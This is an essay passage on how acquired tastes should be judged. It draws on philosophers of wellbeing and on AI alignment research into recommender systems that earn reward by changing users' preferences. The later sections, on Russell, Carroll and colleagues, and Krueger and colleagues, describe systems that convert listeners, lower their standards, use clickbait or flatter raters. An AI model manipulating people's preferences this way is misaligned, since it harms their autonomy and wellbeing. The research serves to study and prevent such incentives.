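Galbraith wrote that one man's consumption becomes his neighbour's wish, and Hayek answered that people usually exaggerate the importance of keeping up with the Joneses. The experiment suggests that it is very important for some products, and survey answers suggest there may be others. In the 2023 version of their paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that 44 percent of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91 percent wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. These questions were hypothetical, so people could say they would give up a Rolex if everybody else did without having to do it.

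Stigler and Becker had described a similar mechanism in their theory of fashion, which assumes that tastes stay fixed. Social distinction is scarce, so when some people gain it by wearing new clothes, others lose it and have to buy new clothes to catch up. Everyone may spend more and end up no more distinguished than before.

This gives sellers a second way to increase demand. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show text messages from Android phones in green and so mark the sender as someone without an iPhone. The green color may increase iPhone sales without making the phones any better. In the table of office workers, a broadcaster could raise the first worker's payment from 8 to 10 by making the series more enjoyable, so that watching is worth 10. It could get the same payment by filling the series with catchphrases that make anyone who hasn't seen it feel foolish,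 so that not watching is worth −2.

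## Which acquired tastes deserve to be satisfied: the philosophers' tests

The students who wished TikTok didn't exist knew what they wanted but couldn't get it by acting alone. The false-chart listener wants song A in the morning and gets it, and she would enjoy it even if nobody else knew the song. In her case, it's unclear whether the want itself should count, and philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding which wants should.

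We can compare her story with two variants. In one, the service put the fifty songs in random order and A happened to come first. In the other, the chart is accurate, but the service has noticed that she will listen to almost anything when she is lonely at two in the morning, and it plays her A at that hour because it pays a lower royalty on A. After a month she loves A equally in all three versions, but the cause of her taste is merely arbitrary in the shuffled one, deceptive in the original and exploitative in the late-night one.

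### Giving someone a want and then satisfying it

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the simplest desire-satisfaction theory as the view that wellbeing is getting what you want. On this view the service is easy to defend, because the listener has gained a strong desire and it is satisfied every morning.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argued against adding up satisfied desires in this way by imagining a drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour. You have ample supplies, and the injections feel neither good nor bad. You would have preferred not to become an addict, and you will always mildly regret it. If we add up satisfied desires, the strong desire you satisfy every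 morning outweighs the mild regret, so the person who injected you has benefited you. Parfit finds this implausible, which seems right.

The result depends partly on how we add up desires. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, sets out four rules for turning desires into a level of wellbeing. Leaving aversions aside, let $D_x$ be the strength of a person's desire for $x$, and let $S_x$ be how far she gets it, from 0 to 1. Suppose her desires have a total strength of 100, and 80 of that is satisfied, including a desire of strength 10 not to be addicted to anything. The drug frustrates this desire and adds a craving of strength 30, which she satisfies. Love of song A adds a satisfied desire of strength 10 and frustrates no others.

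| Rule | Formula | Before | With love of song A | With the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | $\sum D_x S_x$ | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Satisfaction minus frustration | $\sum D_x (2S_x - 1)$ | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Proportion satisfied | $\sum D_x S_x / \sum D_x$ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Frustration only | $-\sum D_x (1 - S_x)$ | −20 | −20 | −30 |

If we count total satisfaction, the drug is better for her than the song, and if we subtract frustration, they are equally good. The proportion rule excludes the drug with these numbers, but would allow it if the craving were stronger than 50. Only the last rule excludes it however strong the craving is.

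That rule comes from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who wrote in 1998 that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, 2023). In his example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. She now has a new, satisfied desire, but it seems absurd to say that we have helped her. Peter Singer once compared creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger; satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

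On Fehige's view, the service did the listener no good by giving her a desire for A and then satisfying it. But now that she has the desire, withholding the song would frustrate it and make her worse off. So the service should keep playing A, but it shouldn't take credit for doing so.

Hemmerich offers two cases against Fehige's rule. Anna is depressed, and her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. Under Fehige's rule, she is as well off as anyone can be, because none of her desires is frustrated. Beth is in prison and longs to be free. She could escape through a tunnel, which might fail but probably won't, or take a pill that is certain to remove the longing. Under that rule, she should take the pill. Both objections are serious, and the first applies directly to music. If a friend coaxed Anna into loving a song, most of us would think her life had improved, but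 under Fehige's rule it could only stay the same or get worse.

Rules that count gaining a new satisfied desire as a benefit have their own weakness, because they also count trivial desires. Hemmerich gives the example of an adult who wants to live past the age of five. Under such rules, a music service could improve its listeners' lives by persuading them to want whatever it was already playing.

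Anna's song delights her every morning, whereas Kate gets nothing from the tree, and Parfit stipulated that neither the craving nor the injection is pleasant. So even if satisfying a desire has no value in itself, Anna benefits if pleasure has value, and she benefits as much in the shuffled and late-night versions as in the original.

### Comparing the lives she could have had

Parfit handles the drug case by counting only *global* preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict whether or not you became one. The morning cravings aren't counted separately, because you took them into account when you formed that preference. The listener would presumably prefer a life in which she loves song A to one in which she loves no song. But between a life in which she loves A and one in which she loves B, she may well prefer whichever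 she already has.

Parfit considers a choice like this, between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Suppose he would never regret either choice. If a lack of regret showed that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other. So we have to compare the preferences he would have in each case, including how strong they would be. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone out but very glad to have stayed in, staying in is better for him. Heathwood (2020), in a guide to Parfit's text, interprets Parfit as rejecting the idea that a person's actual desires determine how well things would have gone otherwise.

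By this test, the false chart harmed the listener if she would have been gladder with B, even though she will never regret A. Von Weizsäcker's theory of adaptive preferences can't settle this case. But the test assumes that we can compare the gladness of two versions of her with different tastes, and it favors intense feeling, which a service might be able to produce. If the service turned her into an obsessive fan of A, the test could favor A over B even though the song was no better than before.

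It is also not obvious that a person should always move to the life with the most satisfaction. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a hypothetical pill that would make a happy person abandon their goals, career and loved ones but raise their lifetime wellbeing. The essay argues that someone who prefers to honour their existing attachments could be worse off for taking the pill. The listener had no attachment to give up when she started playing A, so she has less to complain about than a fan would if her service had gradually weaned her off a band she had followed for twenty years.

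The theories that Parfit compares also differ on whether the lie itself harms the listener. If only a person's states of mind count, a deception she never discovers does her no harm. If all her preferences about her own life count, and she strongly prefers not to be deceived, the forged chart is bad for her however much she enjoys the song. On an *objective list* theory, some things are good or bad for people whatever they want, and Parfit's examples of bad things include deception and manipulation. Either of the last two theories can therefore give grounds for objecting to the forgery without objecting to her love of the song, and neither gives grounds for objecting to the shuffled list.

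### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why anyone should measure justice by how well people's wants are satisfied if people stop wanting what they can't have. He called such wants *adaptive preferences*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes them as unintentional changes, unlike a deliberate decision to want less. Von Weizsäcker uses the term more broadly, for any tendency to favour what one is used to.

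Elster's simple test is that necessity didn't shape a person's desire to do something if she is free both to do it and not to do it. The listener passes because she could play any of the fifty songs and didn't dismiss B for being unavailable. She would fail if the service had removed B from its catalogue and she had then decided that it probably wasn't much good.

This shows that the check can catch little on a music service, since even the late-night version passes. Elster worried about people with too few options, such as the very poor, who may learn to be content with what they have. A service with millions of songs doesn't need to forbid any of them. The listener was free to play B, but she had no reason to scroll down to it.

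A wider test that rejects any taste with a bad history has to say which causes are bad, because every taste has a cause that its owner didn't choose. Someone may love folk music, for example, because her father owned forty folk records. If an unchosen cause were enough to discredit a taste, every taste would be discredited, as Hayek's example of novels shows.

In *The Rational Criticism of Preferences* (1998), the philosopher Richard Brandt argues that a preference is open to criticism if it comes from, among other things, false beliefs, a temporary mood, overlooked facts, a few abnormal experiences or the suggestions of teachers. But for Brandt, such an origin counts against a preference only if thinking about the facts changes the preference. A love of Jane Austen that began with a teacher's suggestion passes this test if it persists when the reader considers how it began.

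Suppose someone tells the listener the truth. In the original story, she will probably go on loving A. In the shuffled version, she may just laugh. In the late-night version, she might no longer be able to hear A without thinking about how the service used her, in which case her taste has failed by her own standards.

Brandt's test is flawed because the most thoroughly implanted tastes survive it best. A prejudice absorbed in childhood may persist however much the person learns about its origin. In work on autonomy from the early 1990s, John Christman asks instead whether the person would have resisted the process if she had attended to it while it was happening. This test separates acceptable influences from unacceptable ones better. The listener would hardly have objected to a shuffled list, but she would have objected to the forged one and to a service that waited until she was lonely.

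Even so, people can acquire a taste worth having through a process they would have resisted. Many adults are grateful for piano lessons they hated at nine. The way the listener acquired her taste is a reason to stop the forger and to avoid treating her plays as evidence that A suits her better than B, but it seems a poor reason to take the song away from her.

### Wanting to love the song

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), shifted attention from a desire's origin to what the person who has it thinks of it. People have first-order desires, such as a desire for a cigarette, and second-order desires about those desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug and wants not to want it. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that is in one sense not his own.

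The listener has no such conflict, because she is glad to be someone who loves song A. She might feel differently about a catchy advertising jingle she kept humming. By Frankfurt's test, her taste for song A is her own in all three versions, at least until she learns something that makes her want to lose it.

Parfit considered and rejected a rule that would handle the drug case by ignoring any desire a person would rather not have. A person in great pain intensely desires not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have this desire. If unwanted desires didn't count, great pain couldn't be bad for anyone.

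The deeper difficulty is that whatever shaped the lower desire may have shaped the higher one too. If Parfit's drug also made people proud to be addicts, they would endorse every injection. Similarly, if the false chart were titled "Songs for people who really know music", the listener might come to love A and also to want to be the kind of person who loves A, for the same bad reason. Adding a third level, by asking whether she wants to want to be that person, doesn't help if the chart could have influenced that desire as well.

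One response is to require more than approval. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts the satisfaction of an induced preference with the flourishing that comes from a commitment that is informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable. The forgery case fails the first condition, because the listener's endorsement rests partly on a falsehood. Her love of A meets the last condition if she could hear B for a few weeks and change her mind. A service that plays her A every morning involves no new deception after the first day, but it gives her few occasions to reconsider. The same article warns that an AI agent could serve a person's stated aim while gradually narrowing their capacity to change it.

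### Feeds that frustrate and feeds that reveal

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses Frankfurt's distinction to judge recommenders, and finds that they affect people's authenticity for better and for worse.

The harm arises because the signals don't record a user's reasons. Suppose a user skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more, she may think they waste her time and wish they didn't catch her eye, or she may have stopped scrolling because her spouse was talking to her. A system that records only the twelve seconds will recommend more such videos in every case, so it can strengthen a habit she wants to lose.

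As evidence that such conflicts are common, Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their own phone use. Nobody paid them to use the limits, yet 78 percent set binding ones and kept them until the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. This is strong evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do, but weaker evidence about tastes, because a person can want to spend less time on a music service and still be happy with the songs she came to love through it.

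The benefit is self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to ask whether she was bisexual, but she reached the answer herself. Brown compares her to an unhappy lawyer who forms a wish to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. The wish is still the lawyer's own, even though the question helped create it. If so, a recommender can help create a desire without making it less authentic.

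But people can also misread their feeds. In one of Brown's invented cases, Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim and is annoyed to see posts meant for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, so she surrounds herself with progressive friends and sees less of her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live, and not because of anything she did.

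The false-chart listener could easily do the same. After a month of song A, the service offers her more songs like it, and she decides that she has always been that sort of listener. The recommendations stem from a forged number, but they would be just as misleading if they stemmed from something innocent, such as a shuffled list. Brown's examples make it hard to hold that a taste is inauthentic merely because software prompted it. They don't show how often people learn something true from their feeds, since House is the only real person among them.

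### Tastes that nobody can endorse in advance

A person who has never heard a kind of music can't say whether she would endorse loving it. L. A. Paul generalizes this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't learn any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a child. A childless person can't know what parenthood would be like for her, and she can't rely on her present preferences because parenthood may replace them. Paul suggests she can still decide rationally whether she wants to discover who she would become.

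Richard Pettigrew thinks that she can do better than that by finding out how parenthood has gone for people whose lives and personalities resemble hers. Brown defends this way of reasoning but notes that philosophers dispute it.

Growing to love a song is a very small transformation, but the listener faced the same gap on the first day, when she couldn't tell from fifty titles which song would be worth a month of listening. A download count is a crude version of the evidence that Pettigrew recommends. The forgery is therefore worse than it first appears, because people who can't judge for themselves in advance have to rely on other people's reports, and the forger falsified those reports. A shuffled list would have given her no guidance, but it wouldn't have misled her.

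Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), studies people who try to acquire a value. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love symphonies that still bore her. She can't yet act on what is good about them because she can't hear it. She attends for other reasons, such as a grade or her teacher's enthusiasm, but treats these as stand-ins for a better reason that she hopes to understand later. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*. They explain how people can rationally work towards a taste before they can endorse it.

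So the listener's lack of advance approval doesn't count against her love of song A. But she wasn't aspiring to anything either. She played the song because it came first, and her taste for it grew without any decision to acquire it. If she began to listen for the harmonies in the third week because she suspected she had missed something in the song, she had started to aspire in Callard's sense. How the song reached her would then matter less, since the later growth of her taste was partly her own work.

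Judging a change by its results is unreliable because a successful conversion nearly always pleases the convert. A cult recruit, like the music student, says he can now see things he couldn't see before. He may sincerely describe his first months as aspiration, when the leader's praise stood in for a truth he would later grasp. To tell the two apart, we have to know whether what they learned to see is real.

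### The verdict of practised judges

David Hume thought we can sometimes know this. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a cask of wine. One finds it good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other except for a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom, which shows that both men had noticed something real that the others missed.

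No physical evidence can settle whether a song is good, so Hume relied on good judges. They have sound sense and fine perception, have practised on the art in question, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Their joint verdict is the standard. The listener has had a lot of practice with song A, but she hasn't compared it with the other forty-nine, and the forged chart prejudiced her in its favour, so Hume wouldn't trust her opinion that it is the best of the fifty.

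Hume might still accept her preference. He allowed for blameless differences of temperament and age: a man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If good judges were split between A and B, she would have lost nothing by coming to prefer A. Hume also believed that prejudice can make a bad poet popular for a time but never lastingly. Van de Rijt found something similar when the Music Lab songs recovered from their false counts.

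If the judges all prefer B, they would have to explain why she should care. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who holds that something can be good for a person only if it is connected to things that would appeal to him at least a little if he were rational and well informed. If she gave B a fair try for a month and still felt nothing for it, it is hard to believe that she would be better off with it. But the judges' preference matters a great deal to her if it accurately predicts what she would come to love with practice. On this reading, Hume's judges are useful because they can predict what she will enjoy, and someone could test how accurate their predictions are.

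### Whose good taste

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that such judges are free of prejudice. In *Distinction* (1979), he used French surveys from the 1960s to show how closely taste followed education and social class. Teachers and other highly educated people tended to choose works such as Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers were more likely to choose *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that the dominant class gets its preferences accepted as good taste, and that other people then learn to look down on what they themselves enjoy.

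If Bourdieu is right, a panel of critics is another popularity signal, from a smaller and better-educated crowd. The critics may prefer song B because it resembles the music that people like them grew up with. A professor's child didn't choose that upbringing any more than the listener chose her chart, so the critics' taste has an arbitrary cause too. Bourdieu also argues that the ranking built on their taste is deceptive, because it makes a social advantage look like a better ear.

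But a link between taste and class doesn't prove this. Practice takes time, lessons and concert tickets, so we would expect richer people to have more of it even if Hume were entirely right about what it does. The Kinkade experiment, in which students liked the paintings less the more often they saw them, gives Hume a little support, since nobody had to tell the students what critics thought. Bourdieu could answer that university students already share the critics' attitudes. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the study with people from many backgrounds.

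Bourdieu's evidence weakens the case for overruling anyone. If critics can't show that their verdict reflects more than their schooling, they shouldn't tell the listener that her mornings are worth less than she thinks. They can still tell her what to listen for in B and let her decide whether she hears it.

### When the number becomes the value

C. Thi Nguyen describes a way values can go wrong, and the account doesn't depend on expert taste. In what Nguyen calls *value capture*, a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count instead. A student who came to university out of curiosity starts choosing courses for the grades.

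The false-chart listener has not undergone value capture so far. The chart led her to song A, and she now loves the song itself. Her values would be captured if A began to sound duller to her when it fell to twelfth place, or if she started choosing all her music by rank because "good" had come to mean "near the top" to her. A songwriter is at greater risk because they may see a play count every morning and no other sign of what listeners thought of the song.

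Nguyen's standard is the person's own fuller values, so it avoids Bourdieu's complaint about critics. But the standard fails when those values were no better than the number that replaced them. A man who never thought about his health may do well to care about steps, and a newcomer to jazz has no rich values about it for a chart to replace. Simple measures also help strangers compare their experiences. Nguyen accepts that these measures are useful but objects to people using them to decide what matters, because institutions design metrics to work the same way for everyone, not to suit a particular person's life.

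This kind of harm can occur without anyone lying to or exploiting the listener. If the downloads had been genuine, she would have been at least as likely to start caring about the chart for its own sake, and she would have had less reason to stop.

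## What an AI rewarded for satisfaction does when tastes can change

The philosophers' tests apply to tastes that people already have, but a system rewarded for satisfying people can also affect which tastes they acquire. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such a system can earn its reward in a harmful way, by changing people until they are easier to satisfy. Suppose the designers of a social network reward its algorithm for each click on a post, expecting it to find posts that people like. The algorithm can also gain clicks by changing people so that their clicks are more predictable, and Russell thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable than others.

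The algorithm doesn't need a model of people for this to happen. If it tries many sequences of posts and some leave people easier to please, those sequences earn more reward, and training makes them more common.

Russell also claimed that social media algorithms were already doing this, with grave political consequences. This claim is much stronger, and there are good reasons to doubt it. An algorithm might learn to show people what they already want, which is fairly easy, and hardly learn to change what they want, which is slow and difficult. A recommendation can also raise later clicks without changing anyone's taste, by making a user aware that a channel exists. These doubts concern how much influence real systems have, so even if they are right, we still need to know what a system would do if it could change tastes.

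### A reward function that can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, adapt the standard model of reinforcement learning, which assumes that the reward function stays fixed. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which can change at every step and determines how the person scores the system's actions. The model has two main parts:

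$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first is the probability that the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$ and the person to cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$ after the system takes action $a_t$. The second is the reward that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give that step.

The variable $\theta$ covers beliefs and moods as well as tastes. The false-chart listener's $\theta$ changed when she believed the forged count on the first day, and again as she grew fond of song A. The model treats both changes alike, although telling her the truth would reverse only the first. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods of learning rewards from behaviour can't reliably separate beliefs from tastes either.

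They call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In symbols, no policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

To decide whether a system has influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. The inaction baseline is how the person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing, a policy written $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy $\pi^*$ under that objective departs from this baseline:

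$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This definition includes side effects. If every best policy changes people's tastes, the system has an influence incentive even if the change itself adds nothing to its reward.

A designer must decide which of the listener's tastes to use when scoring each song, even if a single reward function treats taste as part of the situation, like the time of day. The listener's taste while the song is playing is only one option.

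### The niche fan and the hit fan

Suppose a listener values niche songs at 6 and hits at 2. If the service plays her one hit, she becomes a hit fan and values hits at 8 and niche songs at 1. She stays that way as long as the hits continue, but a single niche song brings back her old taste. If the service does nothing, she hears the library she built herself, which contains only niche songs. The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy is to play only niche songs if judged by her original taste, and only hits if judged by her new one.

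*Real-time reward* scores each song by the taste she has while she hears it, and adds up the scores:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0} + R_{\theta_1} + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}$$

If the service converts her at the start, the first hit earns 2 and each later one earns 8. If it leaves her alone, every song earns 6. Conversion therefore pays when

$$2 + 8(H-1) > 6H$$

Both totals are 18 over three songs. Over four, conversion earns 26 and leaving her alone earns 24, so conversion gives the higher real-time reward from four songs onwards.

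*Final reward* scores every song by the listener's taste at the end, which favours converting her to hits immediately. One hit makes her a hit fan, so she scores it at 8, whereas a niche song would have earned 6. Her dislike of the hit while it was playing doesn't count. *Initial reward* uses her taste at the start, so a hit always earns 2 and a niche song 6, and the service never has a reason to convert her.

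One could defend the conversion by saying that a listener who gets 8 from each song is better off than one who gets 6. This assumes that the niche fan's points and the hit fan's points measure the same thing, which the economists couldn't assume when a shopper's taste in lamps changed. Carroll and colleagues also give a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against the preferences of both versions of a person. Adapted to songs, their case has a demanding listener who values good songs at 5 and bland ones at 0. A bland song makes her easygoing, and she then values good songs at 25 and bland ones at 20. A good song makes her demanding again.

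Both versions of this listener prefer good songs, so it's clear which songs the service should play. Yet two good songs earn a total reward of 10, while a bland song followed by a good one earns 25. Over a longer run, real-time reward favours bland songs until the last one. The service gains by lowering her standards, much as Russell feared, even though neither version of her would choose the songs it plays.

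### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons create influence incentives under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers cases with two possible reward functions, where the effects of actions are certain and the person can't change back. If some policy gives a higher average real-time reward per step in the very long run after the person's reward function changes than any policy can give without the change, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

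The system loses reward once, when it changes the listener's taste, and gains reward at every later step. Suppose the listener's conversion is permanent. The service loses 4 on the first hit, which earns 2 instead of 6, and gains 2 on every later song. Even if she had hated the first hit so much that it earned −100, converting her would still increase the total reward over 55 songs. Giving later rewards less weight prevents this only if the discount is steep. If each song counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before and the songs never end, conversion increases the discounted total whenever $\gamma$ is above two thirds.

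Short horizons prevent some kinds of influence but not all. A system that looks only three songs ahead gains nothing by converting the listener, and it can't learn any form of influence that takes longer than its horizon. But some influence, such as clickbait, raises the reward immediately and does its damage later. Suppose the service can put a misleading label on a niche song, so that the listener plays it eagerly and it earns 9. She then trusts the service less, and every later song earns only 3. A system that looks one song ahead uses the label, because 9 is more than 6. A system that looks two songs ahead does better to start with an honest song. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

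So a longer horizon can remove the incentive to mislead listeners but create an incentive to convert them. In this example, a service that looked two songs ahead and replanned after every song would neither mislead nor convert. It would always plan to put the misleading label on the second song, then make a new plan before reaching it. But to choose that horizon, a designer would have to know how quickly each kind of influence increases the service's reward, which varies between listeners.

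It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. Suppose a music service predicts how much longer a listener's session will last after each song it could play next, and always plays the song with the highest prediction. Each prediction includes the song's effect on later listening, even though the service chooses one song at a time. If the service keeps retraining on the results, under ideal conditions it ends up with the policy that reinforcement learning would have found for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube was optimizing session watch time in this one-step way in 2016.

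### When the clock starts after the promotion

Initial reward protected the niche fan because the service measured her taste before anyone had changed it. If a record label's promotion had turned her into a hit fan a week before that measurement, initial reward would score every hit at 8 and every niche song at 1. The service would then play only hits, and each one would renew her taste for hits, even though a single niche song would have ended it.

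If a friend plays her a niche song and her old taste comes back, the service still plays her another hit. She now values that hit at 2, but the service still scores it at 8. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The service could measure her taste again every month, but if it has been playing her hits in the meantime, it will keep finding that she prefers them.

If the label had run the same promotion a day after the measurement, a service optimizing initial reward would instead have played niche songs until her old taste returned. Which taste the service favors depends on the date of the measurement, not on which taste is better for her. A real service also cannot find a date before all promotion. The teenagers in Music Lab, for example, had heard years of radio before they saw their first download count.

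### Eight ways to score a changing taste

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table shows what the service would play under each one over a long run of songs, starting with either the niche fan or the hit fan that the promotion created.

| Objective | Taste that scores each song | Niche fan at the start | Hit fan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has as she hears it | Hits | Hits |
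| Final reward | The one she has at the end | Hits | Hits |
| Initial reward | The one she has at the start | Niche songs | Hits |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at that point under inaction | Niche songs | One hit, then niche songs |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she has as she hears it, which must develop as it would under inaction | Niche songs | Niche songs |
| Myopic reward | The one she has now, looking one song ahead | Niche songs | Hits |
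| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could have | Niche songs | Niche songs |

Two of these objectives resemble common practice. Using reinforcement learning to train a recommender to get clicks is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the person's tastes at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already influenced them.

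An AI assistant that optimizes initial reward is scored by the tastes a person started with, but it can still change those tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Under initial reward, the assistant should persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it. He would be miserable, but the assistant would score well because its reward depends on the ambition he used to have.

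Natural shifts reward has the same weakness, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It handles the promoted hit fan better, because it lets her new taste fade as it would have anyway. But it doesn't reward helping people develop beyond what they would have managed alone. The student who took a music class to learn to love symphonies might still find them boring without help, and a tutor with this objective would judge every symphony by that untrained taste.

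Under constrained real-time reward, the system is not allowed to influence tastes at all, for better or worse. It can't play the promoted hit fan even one more hit, because that would delay the return of her old taste, so she has to hear a niche song that she values at 1. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this objective allows is to do nothing. Under myopic reward, the system leaves the niche fan's taste alone, because a hit would earn less than a niche song on the next play. But it keeps playing hits to the promoted hit fan, and the objective also permits clickbait.

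Privileged reward works well if the designer knows which taste is the right one, but the numbers alone don't determine that. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want until he has become a conspiracy theorist. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she doesn't want until she has started. The two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective based only on the numbers must treat them alike, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. The same problem applies to the niche fan, whose conversion to the hits would sound like an education if the hits were string quartets and the niche songs were advertising jingles, even though the numbers would be the same.

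The last objective, ParetoUD, takes its name from Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It accepts a policy only if every taste the person could have scores it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved by the standards of one taste without becoming worse by the standards of another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst outcome whether undecided, set on cooking or set on teaching, so the system may encourage either career.

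The listener's two tastes don't agree in this way. Every hit is worth 4 less to the niche fan than her own library, so the service must play only niche songs, even to a hit fan who values them at 1. But if doing nothing means silence, which is worth 0 to both fans, every song is an improvement for both, and the service may play any mixture of hits and niche songs, including only hits. A service that has to put something at the top of the screen has no obvious way of doing nothing, so this supposedly cautious objective could permit almost anything or almost nothing, depending on what we count as inaction.

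Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no neat solution. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail on a real service, where most songs don't change anyone's taste much. A designer choosing among the objectives would also need to know how often each one fails.

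### One listener in the model, many on the service

The model includes only one person, but a system that uses popularity signals can change what someone likes by changing what others appear to have chosen.

Suppose a music service has 100 fans of niche music, and each of them will try a certain hit song once she sees that 20 others have played it. The service pushes the song on 20 of them. The play count beside the title reaches 20, the other 80 try the song, and all 100 become fans of hits.

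If the service had done nothing to just one of the 80, she would still have become a hit fan, because the count would still have been there. By that test the service influenced only 20 people. But if it had done nothing to anybody, the count would have stayed at zero and there would still be 100 niche fans. An inaction baseline that covers one person at a time therefore misses most of the influence. So does an experiment that turns off recommendations for a few randomly chosen users who still see everyone else's choices. The Music Lab design avoids this problem because it compares whole markets.

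Carroll and colleagues suggest adapting their model to groups by using the changing reward function to represent a group's combined preferences. The model would then at least show that the whole group had changed, but a single score for the group would hide any listeners the change made worse off. The score would also need to include the value of sharing a song with others, since a hit may be worth 8 to each fan partly because the other 99 know it.

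The size of the original push may also be a poor guide to its effect. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of financial markets in which traders' responses to one another can create bubbles without a corresponding outside shock. If tastes spread in a similar way, a slight change in a ranking could greatly change what people like, and nobody would find the cause by looking at one user's recommendations.

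### What simulated systems learn

Researchers have used simulations in which an algorithm can earn more reward by changing users' tastes to test whether ordinary learning algorithms do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by changing them. They wanted to know whether a learner meant to maximize only immediate reward might still change its users.

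In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent that counts only the present round should always defect, and simple learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this change, many of the agents cooperated. A copy that had cooperated in the last round scored better in the current one, so it was less likely to be replaced. The selection process therefore favoured copies that behaved as if they were looking ahead, even though none of them was.

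Even without this extra layer, the standard algorithm Q-learning cooperated persistently in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore all future reward. This makes short horizons an even weaker safeguard, because a designer can set the horizon to one step and still get long-run behaviour.

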